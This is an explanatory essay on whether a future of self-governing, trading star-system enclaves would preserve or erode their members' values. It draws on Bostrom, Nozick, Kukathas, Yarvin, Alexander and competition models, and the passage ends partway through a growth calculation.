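# A universe of self-governing enclaves that trade: would it preserve or erode the values of its members?

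## What an enclave universe is and what it means to preserve a value

An enclave universe is a long-term future in which many self-governing communities, called enclaves, trade with one another while each lives by its own values and none directs how another lives. It might contain a thousand settled star systems. In one, a few million biological humans farm by hand and keep a religious calendar. In another, people who exist only as software think at a thousand times human speed and spend most of that time on mathematics. Another is nearly all wilderness, with a small staff of wardens. Moving goods between stars takes enormous amounts of energy, while sending information takes almost none, so the systems mostly exchange designs, knowledge and claims on resources. The mathematicians might send the wardens plans for a better telescope in return for title to an uninhabited star that the wardens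 have no use for.

Whether such an arrangement would preserve these ways of life or slowly erode them is disputed in political philosophy and in macrostrategy, the study of what shapes the long-run course of civilisation. Much of the dispute depends on what counts as preserving a value and on who, if anyone, has authority over the enclaves.

### Enclaves, multipolar orders and singletons

An enclave is a community that controls its own territory and resources, makes its own rules and answers to no higher authority on internal matters. A star system of monks who answer to nobody about how they live would be an enclave, but a monastery in France is not, because a French court can overrule the abbot. Enclaves can still share a common authority over other matters, such as war between systems or the right to claim an empty star.

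A multipolar order has several independent powers at the highest level, none able to rule the others. *Superintelligence 17*, a reading-group guide to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, says that forecasting such an order also requires information about how the powers interact.

A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) says it can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and can control major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship or a sufficiently powerful machine. It could also be a moral code that told its followers to favour one another, if enough people adopted it that holdouts found it in their interest to join. Bostrom also includes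 the case in which all advanced cultures come to accept the same basic values. A world order is not a singleton if an independent rival is close enough to affect it, so a government of the whole Earth would not qualify if there were self-governing space colonies within reach. Many singletons could exist in one universe if they were too far apart to influence each other.

An enclave universe therefore need not be multipolar. Bostrom describes a singleton that its inhabitants would hardly notice, a machine that guarantees security and does little else. Communities under such a machine could run their own affairs and so count as enclaves, but only while its design kept it from interfering, because a singleton by definition has the power to interfere. Enclaves in a multipolar order depend instead on their own strength and that of their allies.

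No sharp line separates the two kinds of order, as loose federations show. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, the researcher Guive Assadi is unsure whether the United States was one state or many under the Articles of Confederation, from 1781 to 1789. Max Weber's test of who holds the monopoly on legitimate violence gives no clear answer for those years, and a similar worldwide confederation would be just as hard to classify.

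A treaty with an enforcement body raises the same difficulty. The International Atomic Energy Agency can withhold help with civilian nuclear power from a country it judges to be building weapons, but it cannot use force. Assadi holds that global bodies of this type would become a world government once they could enforce their decisions directly. Yet Assadi classes "treaty bots", robots that rival powers might build together to enforce an agreement between them, as coordination among independent powers. These robots would enforce the agreement directly, but it would be hard to identify anyone who governs.

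In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) imagines a war over resources among minds that can bind themselves to a coalition permanently and verifiably, perhaps through technologies that scan minds and control motivation. The winners might have no ruler apart from their pact. Bostrom still classes the coalition as a kind of singleton, because no member can defect and the pact can enforce basic laws on its members. For an enclave inside any of these arrangements, the label matters less than which actions the arrangement can stop and whether a member can leave.

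### Survival, share and fidelity

Three measures of preservation are easy to confuse. Survival is whether a value's holders still exist. Share is the fraction of resources they control. Fidelity is how close their values are to the original ones.

The spread of farming shows that survival, fidelity and share do not always go together. Farming produced more food from the same land than foraging, so farming societies were larger and tended to win fights over land. In Assadi's account, foragers had to migrate, die or take up farming over thousands of years. Those who took up farming survived as peoples but lost their way of life, and so did not keep fidelity. Any band that refused to change and died out kept its fidelity but did not survive. On the Andaman Islands, which farmers could not reach until ocean navigation improved, some groups still forage today. They have kept both survival and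 fidelity, but their share of the world's land and people has shrunk to almost nothing. An enclave could also keep its share and lose its fidelity. It might hold its one per cent of the stars for a million years by redesigning each generation to work harder and want less, until nobody in it cared about anything the first settlers had cared about.

The distinction between survival and share goes back to Bostrom, who describes two ways "eudaemonic" agents could be outcompeted. These agents remain conscious and do some things for their own sake, such as play, art and friendship. They might lose their resources to more efficient rivals and go extinct, or they might survive, perhaps in undiminished numbers, while their share of the population and wealth keeps shrinking. Bostrom regards the second outcome as a disaster too, because the rivals would consume matter and energy that could have served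 something worthwhile.

How bad a falling share is depends on how much the total grows. Going from ten systems out of a thousand to a hundred out of a hundred thousand cuts the share from one per cent to a tenth of one per cent, but gives ten times the territory. Bostrom grants that agents with no eudaemonic interests could be good to have around if they enlarged the total by enough. Once every reachable resource has an owner, however, the total stops growing, and a smaller share means fewer resources.

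Fidelity and survival are not fully independent either. In *The Edges of Our Universe*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2021) observes that a civilisation might drift so far from its first values that we would be tempted to say it had not survived and something else had replaced it. A value therefore survives only if it keeps some minimum of fidelity, and where to set that minimum is partly a matter of choice.

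The people who hold a value need not do any of the work that sustains them. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025), in *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete*, separates labour from the values directing it and from the things valued. When parents hire a guard for their children, the guard supplies the labour, the parents' values direct it, and the children are what the parents value. Carlsmith expects humans to be far worse workers than machines, but human values might still govern a large share of the universe if the machines acted on them.

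### Whose values

Whether an enclave has preserved a value depends on whose version of the value we compare against, and the founders' version is only one option. *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, an essay from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes how founders could make their wishes last. They would write a constitution, build an AI that understands it and has the goal of enforcing it, and give that AI the power to do so. They would also store copies of the AI in several places in case of accidents. As later versions learn and change, the original could be loaded again to check that they still pursue the same goal. The essay compares this to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to decide what the US Constitution means, and treating their decision as final.

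Such a scheme would protect the founders' values for as long as it worked. But descendants who came to disagree would live under rules they rejected, so an enclave could stay perfectly faithful to its founders' values and still not serve those of its present members. Forethought expects that most future beings will be designed, with preferences that somebody chose for them. Founders with this power could prevent such disagreement by making every later member agree with them, though many people will like that even less.

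An enclave that amends its rules whenever its members change their minds always serves its present members, but its values may end up far from where they began. Value erosion means the loss of what people care about through competitive pressure that nobody chose, so a change that members reach by argument and experience is not erosion. Either kind of change can produce a low score on fidelity, so we have to know why the values changed to tell them apart.

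Diversity is a property of the whole set of enclaves, and it can change independently of whether each enclave preserves its members' values. All thousand systems might abandon their founding values and develop a thousand new ways of life. Or each might faithfully follow its own members' wishes and all might adopt the same way of life, so that diversity disappeared even though everyone kept what they wanted. (On Bostrom's broad definition, that convergence could turn the enclave universe into a singleton.) Counting ways of life can also mislead, since 999 of them might persist in one thousandth of the territory while a single expansionist culture filled the rest.

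### Copying, light and finite resources

A digital mind is a mind that runs on a computer, either an emulated human brain or an artificial intelligence. Bostrom notes that human parents can produce about one child a year, and each child takes about 15 years to mature. A copied mind is an adult immediately, and a population of such minds could double in days or less. At one doubling a week, and with enough hardware, one mind would become more than eight billion in 33 weeks. The copies can be extremely accurate, because error-correcting codes and repeated checks catch mistakes before a copy starts to run. Assadi stresses that they are also easy to edit. The same technology therefore allows both accurate copying and rapid change. Digital minds can also think faster on faster hardware. At a thousand times human speed, a mind would experience a thousand years in one calendar year.

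Signals can't travel faster than light, and neighbouring stars are a few light-years apart, so sending a question from one system to the next and getting an answer takes most of a decade. A mind running a thousand times faster than a human's would experience several thousand years while it waited.

Between distant galaxies the delay becomes a cap on how many messages can ever pass. The expansion of space is accelerating, and it carries apart all groups of galaxies that gravity does not hold together. The physicist S. Jay Olson (2022), in *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization*, works out the cap with a distance budget. Light that leaves today can eventually cover about 16.6 billion light-years, on a scale that factors out the expansion. A ship that flies at a fraction v of light speed to a colony at distance R uses up R/v of the budget, since light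 would have gone that far in the same time. Every message between colony and home then uses up another R. The number of messages n that fit is given by

R/v + nR = 16.6 billion light-years.

For NGC 300, the nearest large galaxy outside our Local Group, R is about 6 million light-years and n is roughly 2,770, counting each direction separately. For the Perseus–Pisces supercluster, 230 million light-years away, n is about 70. If settlement spreads faster than about 26 per cent of light speed, more than half of the final volume is too far away to send even one message home. Gravity holds the Local Group together, so the expansion of the universe doesn't limit the number of messages within it, and a thousand systems in one galaxy could keep exchanging messages, slowly, for as long as they lasted.

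The resources within reach are finite. Ord estimates that a signal or ship leaving Earth now could affect about 20 billion galaxies, containing between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars. About three galaxies become unreachable each year, as the reachable volume shrinks by about one part in five billion. After roughly 150 billion years, the expansion of the universe will have isolated each group of galaxies from every other. These figures assume that the expansion keeps accelerating, as the standard cosmological model implies. Ord cautions that a substantially different model would need a new analysis.

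Growth by copying reaches this limit quickly. Bostrom points out that even if settlers expanded at light speed in all directions, the rate at which they gained resources would rise only with the square of time. Unchecked copying grows exponentially, and 77 doublings would turn one mind into more minds than there are stars in Ord's highest estimate.

### Two rival claims

One side holds that an enclave universe would erode the values of its members, even if nobody wanted that result. An enclave that spends part of its income on leisure, ritual or care for the weak has less left for growth than a neighbour that spends nothing on them, and even a small difference compounds over long periods. No enclave can prevent this alone, because its laws do not bind its competitors, so Bostrom concludes that only a singleton could keep such a process in check. Carlsmith compares the process to a demanding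 job that leaves no room for holidays, except that here competition removes consciousness itself.

The other side holds that a community nobody can dislodge faces no competitive pressure. If holding a star system takes far fewer resources than seizing it, a condition known as defence dominance, its owners can ignore how fast everyone else grows. Forethought concludes that the starting division of star systems could in principle last indefinitely, altered only by trades and gifts. Minds that do not age and copies that do not degrade would let a community keep its values for billions of years, and trade would bring it more of what it cares about than it could produce alone. No authority would need the power to decide for everyone, perhaps permanently, which ways of life may continue.

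## Models of many self-governing communities under a common framework

Several writers have designed arrangements of this kind, nearly always for humans on Earth. *The Archipelago* (2026), a post on the blog Survey & Range, traces these designs from the philosopher Robert Nozick through the political theorist Chandran Kukathas to the bloggers Curtis Yarvin and Scott Alexander. All four designs would let people with incompatible ideas of a good life live apart under different rules, and depend on people being able to leave a community they dislike.

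The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Freedom of Association* treats the right to exit, the right to exclude and a group's right to run its own affairs as separate rights. The right to exit can conflict with the right to exclude, because if every enclave may turn newcomers away, someone can be free to leave home and still have nowhere else to live.

### Communities under a central authority

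Nozick's model, in the last part of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), starts from a thought experiment in which you can create any world by imagining it, including its inhabitants. Everyone you imagine has the same power, so anybody who prefers a different world can create it and move there. A world is stable if none of its inhabitants can imagine another lasting world that they would rather live in. A talented person would leave a world that gave them little, because the inhabitants of other worlds would gain by offering them more and would compete to do so. Nozick concludes that everyone in a stable world receives what their presence adds to it, unless they all agree to share in some other way.

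In real life, communities take the place of imagined worlds, though Nozick admits that they match only roughly. We cannot create the neighbours we want, communities can attack one another, moving costs money, and some communities will hide the alternatives from their members. He defends the arrangement on the grounds that people differ so much that no single society is likely to suit everyone. Even if one would, nobody is clever enough to design it from scratch, so it is better to try many and let people abandon the ones that fail.

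The communities in Nozick's framework need not be libertarian. A commune may require equal sharing, even from a member who wants to stay but keep a higher income. A central authority stops communities from invading each other, settles conflicts they cannot settle peacefully and enforces each person's right to leave. Nozick identifies this framework with the minimal state, which protects people against force, theft and fraud and does little else. He expressly sets aside the problem of how to control an authority with that much power.

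In *The framework for utopia*, the philosopher Ralf Bader points out another gap in the argument about utopia. The authority is supposed to protect each community's assets, but the argument doesn't establish who owns what. Enclaves dividing up a galaxy would need to settle ownership first.

Alexander's *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (2014), an essay on the blog Slate Star Codex, avoids the problem by imagining free land. A wizard reveals an uncharted archipelago and gives a ship to anyone who can gather enough like-minded friends for a self-sustaining colony. Some settlers allow only wholesome films, others abolish business regulation, and a group of dieters founds a community where nobody may leave an open box of doughnuts in the doctors' lounge. Most communities have a charter and invite only people who agree with it.

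The wizard then organises the communities into a united government, UniGov. Each contributes to an army that crushes anyone who tries to invade a neighbour. UniGov also stops harms that cross borders, such as carbon emissions that would wreck another island's climate, and lets every community decide how much information to accept from outside. If a community wants to live without television, nobody may broadcast to it or send it television sets. Anyone who wants to leave their community can get a free ticket out at a UniGov embassy.

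Free movement creates a tax problem, because parents could move to a community with high taxes and excellent schools, then leave once their children grow up. Alexander suggests that UniGov charge such people extra tax wherever they go, and perhaps keep the money itself so that nobody has to fund a community that oppressed them.

Alexander does not regard the Archipelago as a practical plan, partly because Earth has no vast unsettled frontier. In *Archipelago*, a page of his online book *Meaningness*, David Chapman says that without spare islands, the different societies would need an overarching government whose main job was to keep them from interfering with each other. Unclaimed star systems would provide a new frontier until they had all been claimed.

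### Communities with no ruler above them

Kukathas argues in *The Liberal Archipelago* (2003) that a free society should be an archipelago of competing and overlapping jurisdictions rather than a hierarchy of higher and lower authorities. Norton's review of the book, *Illiberal groups in a liberal society* (2021), contrasts this with the more common liberal view that minorities deserve special rights to protect their culture but must respect the liberal rights of their own members. Kukathas would give minorities no special rights but would let them run themselves as illiberally as they like. Under his proposal, associations would make and enforce their own rules, and anyone who refused to comply would leave or face exclusion.

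Kukathas most wants to protect conscience. As Norton explains, freedom of association has value even for people with no interest in freedom, because it lets them live by their beliefs whether or not they chose them. In this picture, a liberal society is the sea and its associations are islands. The society counts as liberal because it lets people found islands and move between them, however strict life on any one island may be.

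Yarvin relies on profit instead. *Patchwork* (2008) proposes to replace existing governments with tens or hundreds of thousands of tiny sovereign states. Yarvin published it as a series of blog posts under the name Mencius Moldbug, and Cave Complex's *Patchwork, A Reader* reprints the series. Each territory is a patch, and the company that owns it is a realm. Residents can leave but cannot vote, which Yarvin sums up as all "exit" and no "voice". The realm's shareholders appoint a chief executive, the Delegate, who has total power over the patch but whom a majority of shareholders can dismiss at any time. The shareholders jointly hold a cryptographic key that every weapon in the realm's army needs to work, so they could disable the weapons if the Delegate rebelled.

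A realm earns money by making its land valuable, and Yarvin expects this to produce fair laws for the same reason that hotels are polite to their guests. Under the suggested tax, owners name the value of their own property and pay a percentage of it each year, but they must sell to anyone who offers that price, so an owner who names a low figure to save tax risks losing the house. Residents sign a contract that probably includes the right to leave with their belongings for any realm that will accept them, though they cannot enforce the contract. In Astral Codex Ten's *Moldbug Sold Out*, Alexander calls these speculations interesting if perhaps unrealistic and says that Yarvin abandoned them in the late 2010s to pursue political influence.

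*Gaming the Future*, a book by Mark Miller, Christine Peterson and Allison Duettmann, presents the only one of the five models designed with artificial minds and the settlement of space in mind. The model has no founding wizard or sovereign owner. Parties with different goals agree on boundaries and cooperate across them when both sides gain. They also negotiate what counts as a violation, and the lines must be simple enough for everyone to recognise. The book compares these lines to the age of 18 as the threshold of adulthood, which is often wrong about a particular person but works because everybody knows it. Since some technologies would let one party destroy the rest, the book also proposes a physical mechanism to enforce the agreement.

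| Model | Who allots territory | Who enforces borders | Right to leave | Disputes and harms across borders | Who pays for common services |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nozick | Left to a separate theory of property | Central authority | Yes, perhaps subject to debts and contracts | Central authority, if talks fail | Presumably those it protects |
| Alexander | The wizard, then UniGov | UniGov's army | Yes, with free transport and a capital that admits anyone | UniGov, by force if necessary | Communities fund the army; individuals pay UniGov taxes |
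| Kukathas | Associations govern territory they hold | The surrounding liberal society | Yes, as members' main protection | Competing and overlapping jurisdictions | Presumably each association for itself |
| Yarvin | Whoever holds a patch owns it | Each realm for itself | By a contract residents cannot enforce | The realms themselves | Each realm, from property tax |
| *Gaming the Future* | Negotiation among existing powers | An agreed physical mechanism | Parties may cooperate or stay apart | Negotiation around simple, well-known lines | Presumably the parties |

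### Children who know of nowhere else

Children born into a community did not choose it as its founders did. If the community raises them to believe that nothing outside is worth having, they may never use even a secure right to leave.

In Nozick's thought experiment, you may not imagine inhabitants whose description guarantees that they will most want to live in your world. Otherwise you could fill it with contented slaves who would never leave for another world. You also may not give them a past that you know will make them want to live there. Real parents are not bound by these rules, and a sect that teaches its children to dread the outside world does roughly what Nozick forbids. Founders who designed their descendants' preferences, as Forethought expects many to do, would be doing the same.

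Without the rule, the test of a good community gives absurd results. Bader shows that if a community counts as utopian whenever no member would rather be elsewhere, it can pass by brainwashing the dissatisfied or even killing them, because the test covers only the present wishes of people who still exist. Nozick says that children must somehow learn about other communities. But the home community may think it vital that its young never hear of a place of great sexual freedom a hundred miles away, and Nozick offers no way to settle that dispute.

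The profit motive in Yarvin's model gives the least protection to a child who grows up without hearing of a better place. In his account, a realm that traps its residents suffers because they become sullen and work badly. This child would have no reason to be sullen, so the realm would lose little profit by trapping them. Outsiders might refuse to visit or invest if they found out and cared enough, but the child has no say in that.

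Kukathas's theory protects conscience by leaving people free to join and leave associations. In *Living According to Conscience*, Baccarini and Perhat share that aim but argue that the theory doesn't protect conscience adequately. Children are the clearest problem for the theory, since a child who has met only one set of beliefs has had no chance to object to them.

Alexander's answer goes furthest. UniGov enforces strict laws on child-rearing, and every child must take a class from a UniGov representative. The class describes the other communities, gives a basic picture of the world and explains how to ask to leave. Children also learn that people with no particular destination in mind can go to UniGov's capital, which is neutral, and that UniGov offers a ship to anyone who can gather enough support for a new colony.

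Somebody has to decide what basic picture of the world the class teaches, and a community that exists because it rejects the usual picture will see the class as an attack on its purpose. Also, under the definition of an enclave, a community that must obey a higher authority about raising children is not fully self-governing. Still, some outside access to children seems unavoidable if exit is to protect anyone after the founding generation. An age threshold like the one in *Gaming the Future* would not replace that access, especially for a digital mind that begins life as an adult.

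### Members who cannot leave

A community can hold its members by force. Yarvin accepts that a realm that cancelled the right to emigrate would turn its residents into slaves, but he expects the loss of trust, tourists and property buyers to deter realms from doing so. He cites Korea, where the open South is now worth far more than the closed North, although the North was once more industrial. This is good evidence that closed countries become poor, but it also counts against his argument, because poverty has not made North Korea open its border in more than seventy years.

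Yarvin could reply that North Korea has no shareholders to dismiss its rulers. But the power to dismiss rulers is a protection only while a realm's shareholders want money above all. Because shareholders are anonymous and almost anyone may buy shares, people who care more about ruling than about dividends could acquire a majority.

Other people can't leave because nobody will take them. Yarvin imagines a company that takes over San Francisco and sells the slums, whose residents are too poor for the new city. They have a right to move to any realm that accepts them, but a realm run for profit has no reason to accept people who would cost it money. Yarvin calls this an existential challenge to the design. Alexander's capital addresses it directly by promising to admit anyone, but this requires a common government with its own land and money.

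Debts and promises also complicate the freedom to leave a community. Nozick considers someone whose community paid for their education on the understanding that they would use their skills at home. Bader finds that Nozick's two lines of argument give opposite answers in such cases. Nozick's theory of rights implies that a community may hold people to a contract to stay, while his argument about utopia implies that anyone who has come to prefer another community should be free to join it, whatever they signed. If such contracts are binding, a harsh community could ask each member to sign a contract to stay for life on reaching adulthood.

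In the Archipelago, UniGov would burn the city of anyone who used the slightest coercion to keep a person from leaving. The threat might deter coercion, but carrying it out would hurt the people UniGov meant to rescue. A workable enforcer would need narrower tools, such as embassies that can shelter people and get them out. If the communities were in different star systems, the enforcer would have to keep these tools on site, since a call for help would take years to reach the next system.

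Social pressure can trap people even when no guards stop them from leaving. Crooked Timber's *Thinking About Groups* (2017) describes an association that shuns a family, then shuns any white neighbour who refuses to join in. Each member only exercises the right to choose their own company, but together they can maintain something like apartheid, which some of its victims cannot escape in practice.

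Attachment to a community can also keep people from leaving. Nozick observes that it is fairer to tell someone not to join a community than to tell them to leave one that has changed after they have spent decades there. The suggested remedy is a contract that requires a community to compensate members who object when it departs from its agreed structure, and they could use the money to move. Bader adds that making it easier to move might require a state that does more than Nozick's minimal one.

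Alexander hopes that the mere possibility of leaving will restrain oppressors, as a factory owner may have to allow a union once workers can go to the factory down the road. But the evidence in his essay is discouraging. Americans can move to any of fifty states by renting a room, and many prefer Canada's policies to their own. Yet few move for political reasons, and the states do not seem to have converged on better policies. Property, friends, family and jobs keep people where they are. A right to leave probably limits the worst abuses far better than ordinary ones, because only serious mistreatment outweighs these reasons to stay.

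### A community that prepares to attack

Nozick distinguishes people who hope to persuade everyone to adopt their way of life from "imperialistic" utopians, who would force it on everyone. Bader stresses that the framework forbids imperialist behaviour but permits imperialist communities. A community may believe that it ought to rule all the others, and organise itself on that principle, as long as it does not act on that ambition. It is hard to say when building warships counts as acting on it.

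If UniGov's army were strong enough to defeat any fleet, it could wait until one sailed. A weaker army would have to act earlier, which means inspecting communities and judging their intentions. This is hard to reconcile with the rule that each community decides how much contact it has with the rest, since a community that shuts out foreign media may also be keeping out people who could report what it is doing. UniGov's teachers and embassy staff would see some of what happened inside, which may be a better argument for having them than Alexander gives.

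Kukathas's islands lie within a liberal society, which usually already has an army. Independent star systems would have no such society around them. They would be more like Yarvin's realms, each of which has to defend itself. Yarvin concedes that systems of many independent powers have a poor record of stability. They can merge into one state, fall under the strongest member or split into two camps that fight for control of the world, and individual states can turn evil and corrupt others.

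*Gaming the Future* adds the danger of a first strike. If a rival might soon be able to seize everything, each party has a reason to attack before that happens. The authors want a settlement that future powers would expect to lose by overthrowing. Write V for what a power gets by keeping the settlement, W for what it gets from a successful attack, L for what it has left after a failed one, and p for its chance of success. It does better to keep the peace when

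V > pW + (1 − p)L.

Suppose an enclave holds one of a thousand star systems and could attack the others, gaining all thousand if it wins and losing its own if it fails. If it values every system equally, attacking is worthwhile once its chance of success exceeds one in a thousand. If it values all thousand only twice as much as its own, it needs a better than even chance. A settlement that is safe among people who mostly want to be left alone may therefore be very unsafe if even one member has an unlimited desire for resources. Trade and goodwill make peace more valuable, but against such a member the settlement depends on keeping the chance of a successful attack close to zero.

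### Whether free exit would break communities apart

Critics of the Archipelago object that people would leave their communities too readily. People who face punishment would start a new community rather than accept it. Strict moralists often exempt themselves from their own rules, and people who want a king tend to imagine themselves as courtiers or as the king. Each quarrel would cause another split, until most communities had one or two members.

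The American evidence is the obvious reply. People who stay put when a move costs them a day's drive are unlikely to sail for an empty island after every argument. Alexander's wizard also gives ships only to groups large enough to support themselves, so a lone dissenter has to persuade others or join a community that exists. (A digital mind that could copy itself would not need to persuade anyone.)

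Living together also has benefits that a splinter group would lose. Nozick gives an extreme case in which a community of n people produces a total benefit of n² and shares it equally. Each person then receives n, so a community of a hundred gives each member ten times what a community of ten does, and people keep leaving small communities for larger ones. Real communities don't grow without limit, but the example shows that exit can concentrate people as well as scatter them. Nozick also notes that a person can gain a great deal from a community's ordinary social life while taking almost nothing from the others.

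However, this reply weakens the case for exit as a protection. If people stay because they need the hospital or the only decent job, their community can treat them badly without losing them. Free exit protects members best when leaving is easy, but that is also when communities are most likely to split. A community can avoid both problems only if its members stay because they like living with one another.

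Some splits would do no harm. If a religious enclave divides over doctrine, both halves may live more faithfully by their beliefs than the whole did. But splitting harms ways of life that need many people, such as those that depend on a shared language or an orchestra. Bader describes a community that cannot survive without one particular member, who would rather live elsewhere. Forcing that person to stay might leave more people content overall, but a framework that guarantees exit must let them leave, even though the community will end.

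### If the common enforcer is weak or absent

Nozick's central authority, UniGov and the physical mechanism in *Gaming the Future* all do a job that the communities cannot safely leave to each other. How hard that job is depends on how unequal the communities are. Suppose that a thousand equal communities each give one per cent of their income to a common army, and that strength follows spending. The army then has ten communities' worth of income. One aggressor that spends half its income on weapons has half a community's worth and would lose. Twenty such aggressors acting together would slightly outspend the army once they stopped contributing to it, and so would a single community that had grown to twenty times the size of the others. An enforcer that was overwhelmingly strong at the start could therefore become too weak at the same funding rate because some communities grew faster than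 others.

If UniGov weakened, the protections that are hardest to enforce would fail first. It might still deter invasions of its core islands but no longer risk sending teachers into a powerful community or demanding that the community release its prisoners. Strong communities could also ignore the limits on pollution. Their weaker neighbours would have to arm themselves, seek a protector or submit, each of which would leave them less able to live as they choose.

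An enforcer strong enough to prevent all this is also dangerous. Alexander likens the bargain to the one described by Thomas Hobbes, the seventeenth-century philosopher who argued that a ruler could end a war of all against all. The ruler may then become a tyrant. Alexander deals with this risk by imagining citizens who are fiercely proud of UniGov and a government that wants nothing for itself, but he doesn't say who would staff the army or remove a bad commander. Yarvin holds that no government can limit itself, because final authority always rests with some person or group and never with a rule. If he is right, UniGov will stay restrained only as long as the people who control its army want it to. Whether those people would amount to a singleton is a separate question.

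Defence dominance would make invasion much less of a problem, since each enclave could hold its territory without help. But it would make things worse for children and captives, because defences that keep out a conqueror also keep out a UniGov teacher or a rescue ship, which leaves an enclave's members more dependent on its rulers.

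## The argument that competition between enclaves erodes values

In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom describes how ordinary economic competition, without any conquest, might strip a civilisation of what its members care about. He is arguing against what he calls the Panglossian view, which holds that because evolution has already produced minds, language and culture, we can trust it to keep producing things worth having. He offers two scenarios in which evolution continues to produce complexity and intelligence but destroys nearly everything of value.

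### Mindless outsourcers and joyless workers

In Bostrom's Mindless Outsourcers scenario, people run their minds on computers and can rent specialised programs to do parts of their thinking. Someone rents an arithmetic program to balance their accounts and gives up their own ability to do arithmetic. Other programs put their thoughts into words, and eventually one scans their goals and manages their personal life for them. Each step saves money or gives better results, so anyone who insists on thinking for themselves earns less and can afford less hardware. The resulting economy is richer and more intelligent than ours, but nobody in it experiences anything, because the programs that have replaced people's thinking are not conscious.

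In the other scenario, All-Work-And-No-Fun, minds stay conscious but compete for hardware on which to run copies of themselves. Humour, love, games, art and friendship helped our ancestors survive and have children, but they may not help a worker whose success depends on output per hour. The workers who prevail might spend all their time on drudgery aimed, in Bostrom's words, at "improving the eighth decimal of some economic output measure".

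How bad this would be depends partly on what it is like to be such a worker. Assadi suggests that competition might favour minds that take more joy in their work, or that are more afraid of underperforming. A civilisation whose members did little but work would have lost most of what people now value even if they were content, but that would be far better than if they lived in fear.

Sotala (2012), in *Technology will destroy human nature*, compares the process to a 1967 experiment by the biologist Sol Spiegelman. Spiegelman put RNA from a virus in a dish with the raw materials it needed to copy itself, moved some of the copies to a fresh dish, and repeated the transfer. The strands that copied themselves fastest took over. After 74 generations they had shrunk from 4,500 bases to 220, because in the dish the virus no longer needed to make a protein coat, and every unnecessary base slowed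 copying.

Spiegelman's experiment shows how quickly selection can remove whatever replication does not need. However, he supplied everything the RNA needed to be copied, whereas an enclave has to generate energy, do research and guard its territory. Competition would therefore leave an enclave with much more than a bare replicator has. For example, it might keep curiosity because research helps it compete, and lose music because music gives it no advantage.

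### Why restraint at home is not enough

A community that foresaw this could pass laws against it. It might limit how many copies anyone can make, or tax people who do nothing but work to support those who paint or raise children. These laws would change which kinds of people prosper within its borders, and the painters could do well there indefinitely.

If laws that restrain competition among an enclave's members also slow its growth, the enclave will fall behind neighbours that have no such laws, just as a painter without a subsidy would fall behind people who do nothing but work. Restraining competition within enclaves only shifts selection to competition between them, which is why Bostrom looks to a singleton, a single power at the highest level with no rivals.

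This matters for an enclave universe because self-government is the protection it offers. Even if each of a thousand enclaves had complete control over its affairs and a charter its members loved, selection would still act on the charters.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper on how people might gradually lose influence to AI, reports a similar argument about real states. MacInnes and colleagues argue that competition strongly affects how far states support human flourishing, and that an invention that looks beneficial can lower well-being if it makes unequal kinds of state more competitive. On that account, a state may treat its citizens well mainly because doing so happens to make it strong.

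### Four premises

Bostrom does not number the steps of his argument. Applied to enclaves, it depends on four claims:

1. Valued activities cost growth. An enclave that spends resources on what its members care about grows more slowly than one that reinvests everything.
2. Growth brings control. Enclaves that grow faster end up deciding what happens to most resources, including those of slower enclaves.
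3. No agreement stops the race. The enclaves do not manage to bind themselves, or submit to an authority that binds them, to protect the valued activities.
4. The race lasts long enough to matter. Small differences in growth have time to become large differences in power.

If any of these is false, the conclusion doesn't follow.

The claim that valued activities slow growth is a special case of value erosion, a term coined by the political scientist Allan Dafoe. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) traces the term to unpublished notes from 2019. In *AI Governance*, Dafoe (2020) argues that companies in an intense race cut corners on safety when it conflicts with performance, and that the same can happen to anything else of value that conflicts with performance. Dafoe's present-day examples are privacy, relative equality and markets without monopolies. Dafoe (2022) cites an explicit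 version of the argument in Mark Zuckerberg's talking points for an appearance before Congress, which included a warning that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. Anyone who accepts that reasoning gives up some competition at home to gain strength abroad.

A value that slows a group's growth in ordinary times may not be a disadvantage in the long run, though. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) models families of AI systems that can either spend some of their resources on helping humans or spend everything on copying themselves. If the help benefits every family equally, the helpers grow more slowly than their rivals, and selection eliminates helping. But copies within a family share the same software and infrastructure, so one failure can strike many of them at once. If humans prefer to restore the systems that have helped them, a family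 that helps loses less in disasters, and its long-run growth can be higher even though it grows more slowly in ordinary times.

The same reasoning applies to enclaves. Suppose one decade in five is disastrous. A selfish enclave doubles its wealth in each ordinary decade but keeps only a tenth of it in a disastrous one, so its long-run growth is about 10 per cent per decade. A generous enclave grows by only 80 per cent in each ordinary decade, but it keeps half its wealth in a disastrous one because grateful neighbours help it rebuild. Over the long run, it grows by about 39 per cent per decade.

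This exception is fairly narrow. Lo and Zhao find that the advantage vanishes if humans cannot tell helpers from non-helpers accurately enough, or if the systems become good enough at repairing themselves. It also covers only values that lead outsiders to help. A private ritual earns no gratitude, so an enclave that spends a tenth of its income on one gets nothing back in a disaster. (Whether a patient enclave could follow its values and still keep pace with its rivals is a separate objection.)

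A group could also gain control through blackmail, without outgrowing the others. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* points out that a group cannot credibly threaten to destroy lives it values, including those of its own members. Technologies useful for blackmail would therefore favour callous groups, even if those groups were no richer than the others.

An agreement must also last if it is to protect the enclaves' values. In the model by Lo and Zhao, humans can make AI systems helpful by restricting those that are not, but once the restrictions end, helpfulness gradually disappears unless something else continues to reward it. Similarly, if a treaty protected festivals for a thousand years and then lapsed, the enclaves would be in much the same position as before, still facing competition.

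However, competition could do permanent damage even if it eventually ended. Assadi describes two ways competition could determine the long-run future. It could settle into a stable pattern in which the same practices stay advantageous indefinitely. Or it could change what people want, so that even if someone later ended it, people would choose the future according to values formed under competition.

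### Three per cent against two

Suppose that two enclaves start with equal wealth, and that wealth earns a return of 3 per cent a year. One reinvests everything and grows at 3 per cent. The other spends a third of its income on festivals, reinvests the rest and grows at 2 per cent. After t years, the festival enclave's share of their combined wealth is

share = 1 / (1 + (1.03/1.02)^t).

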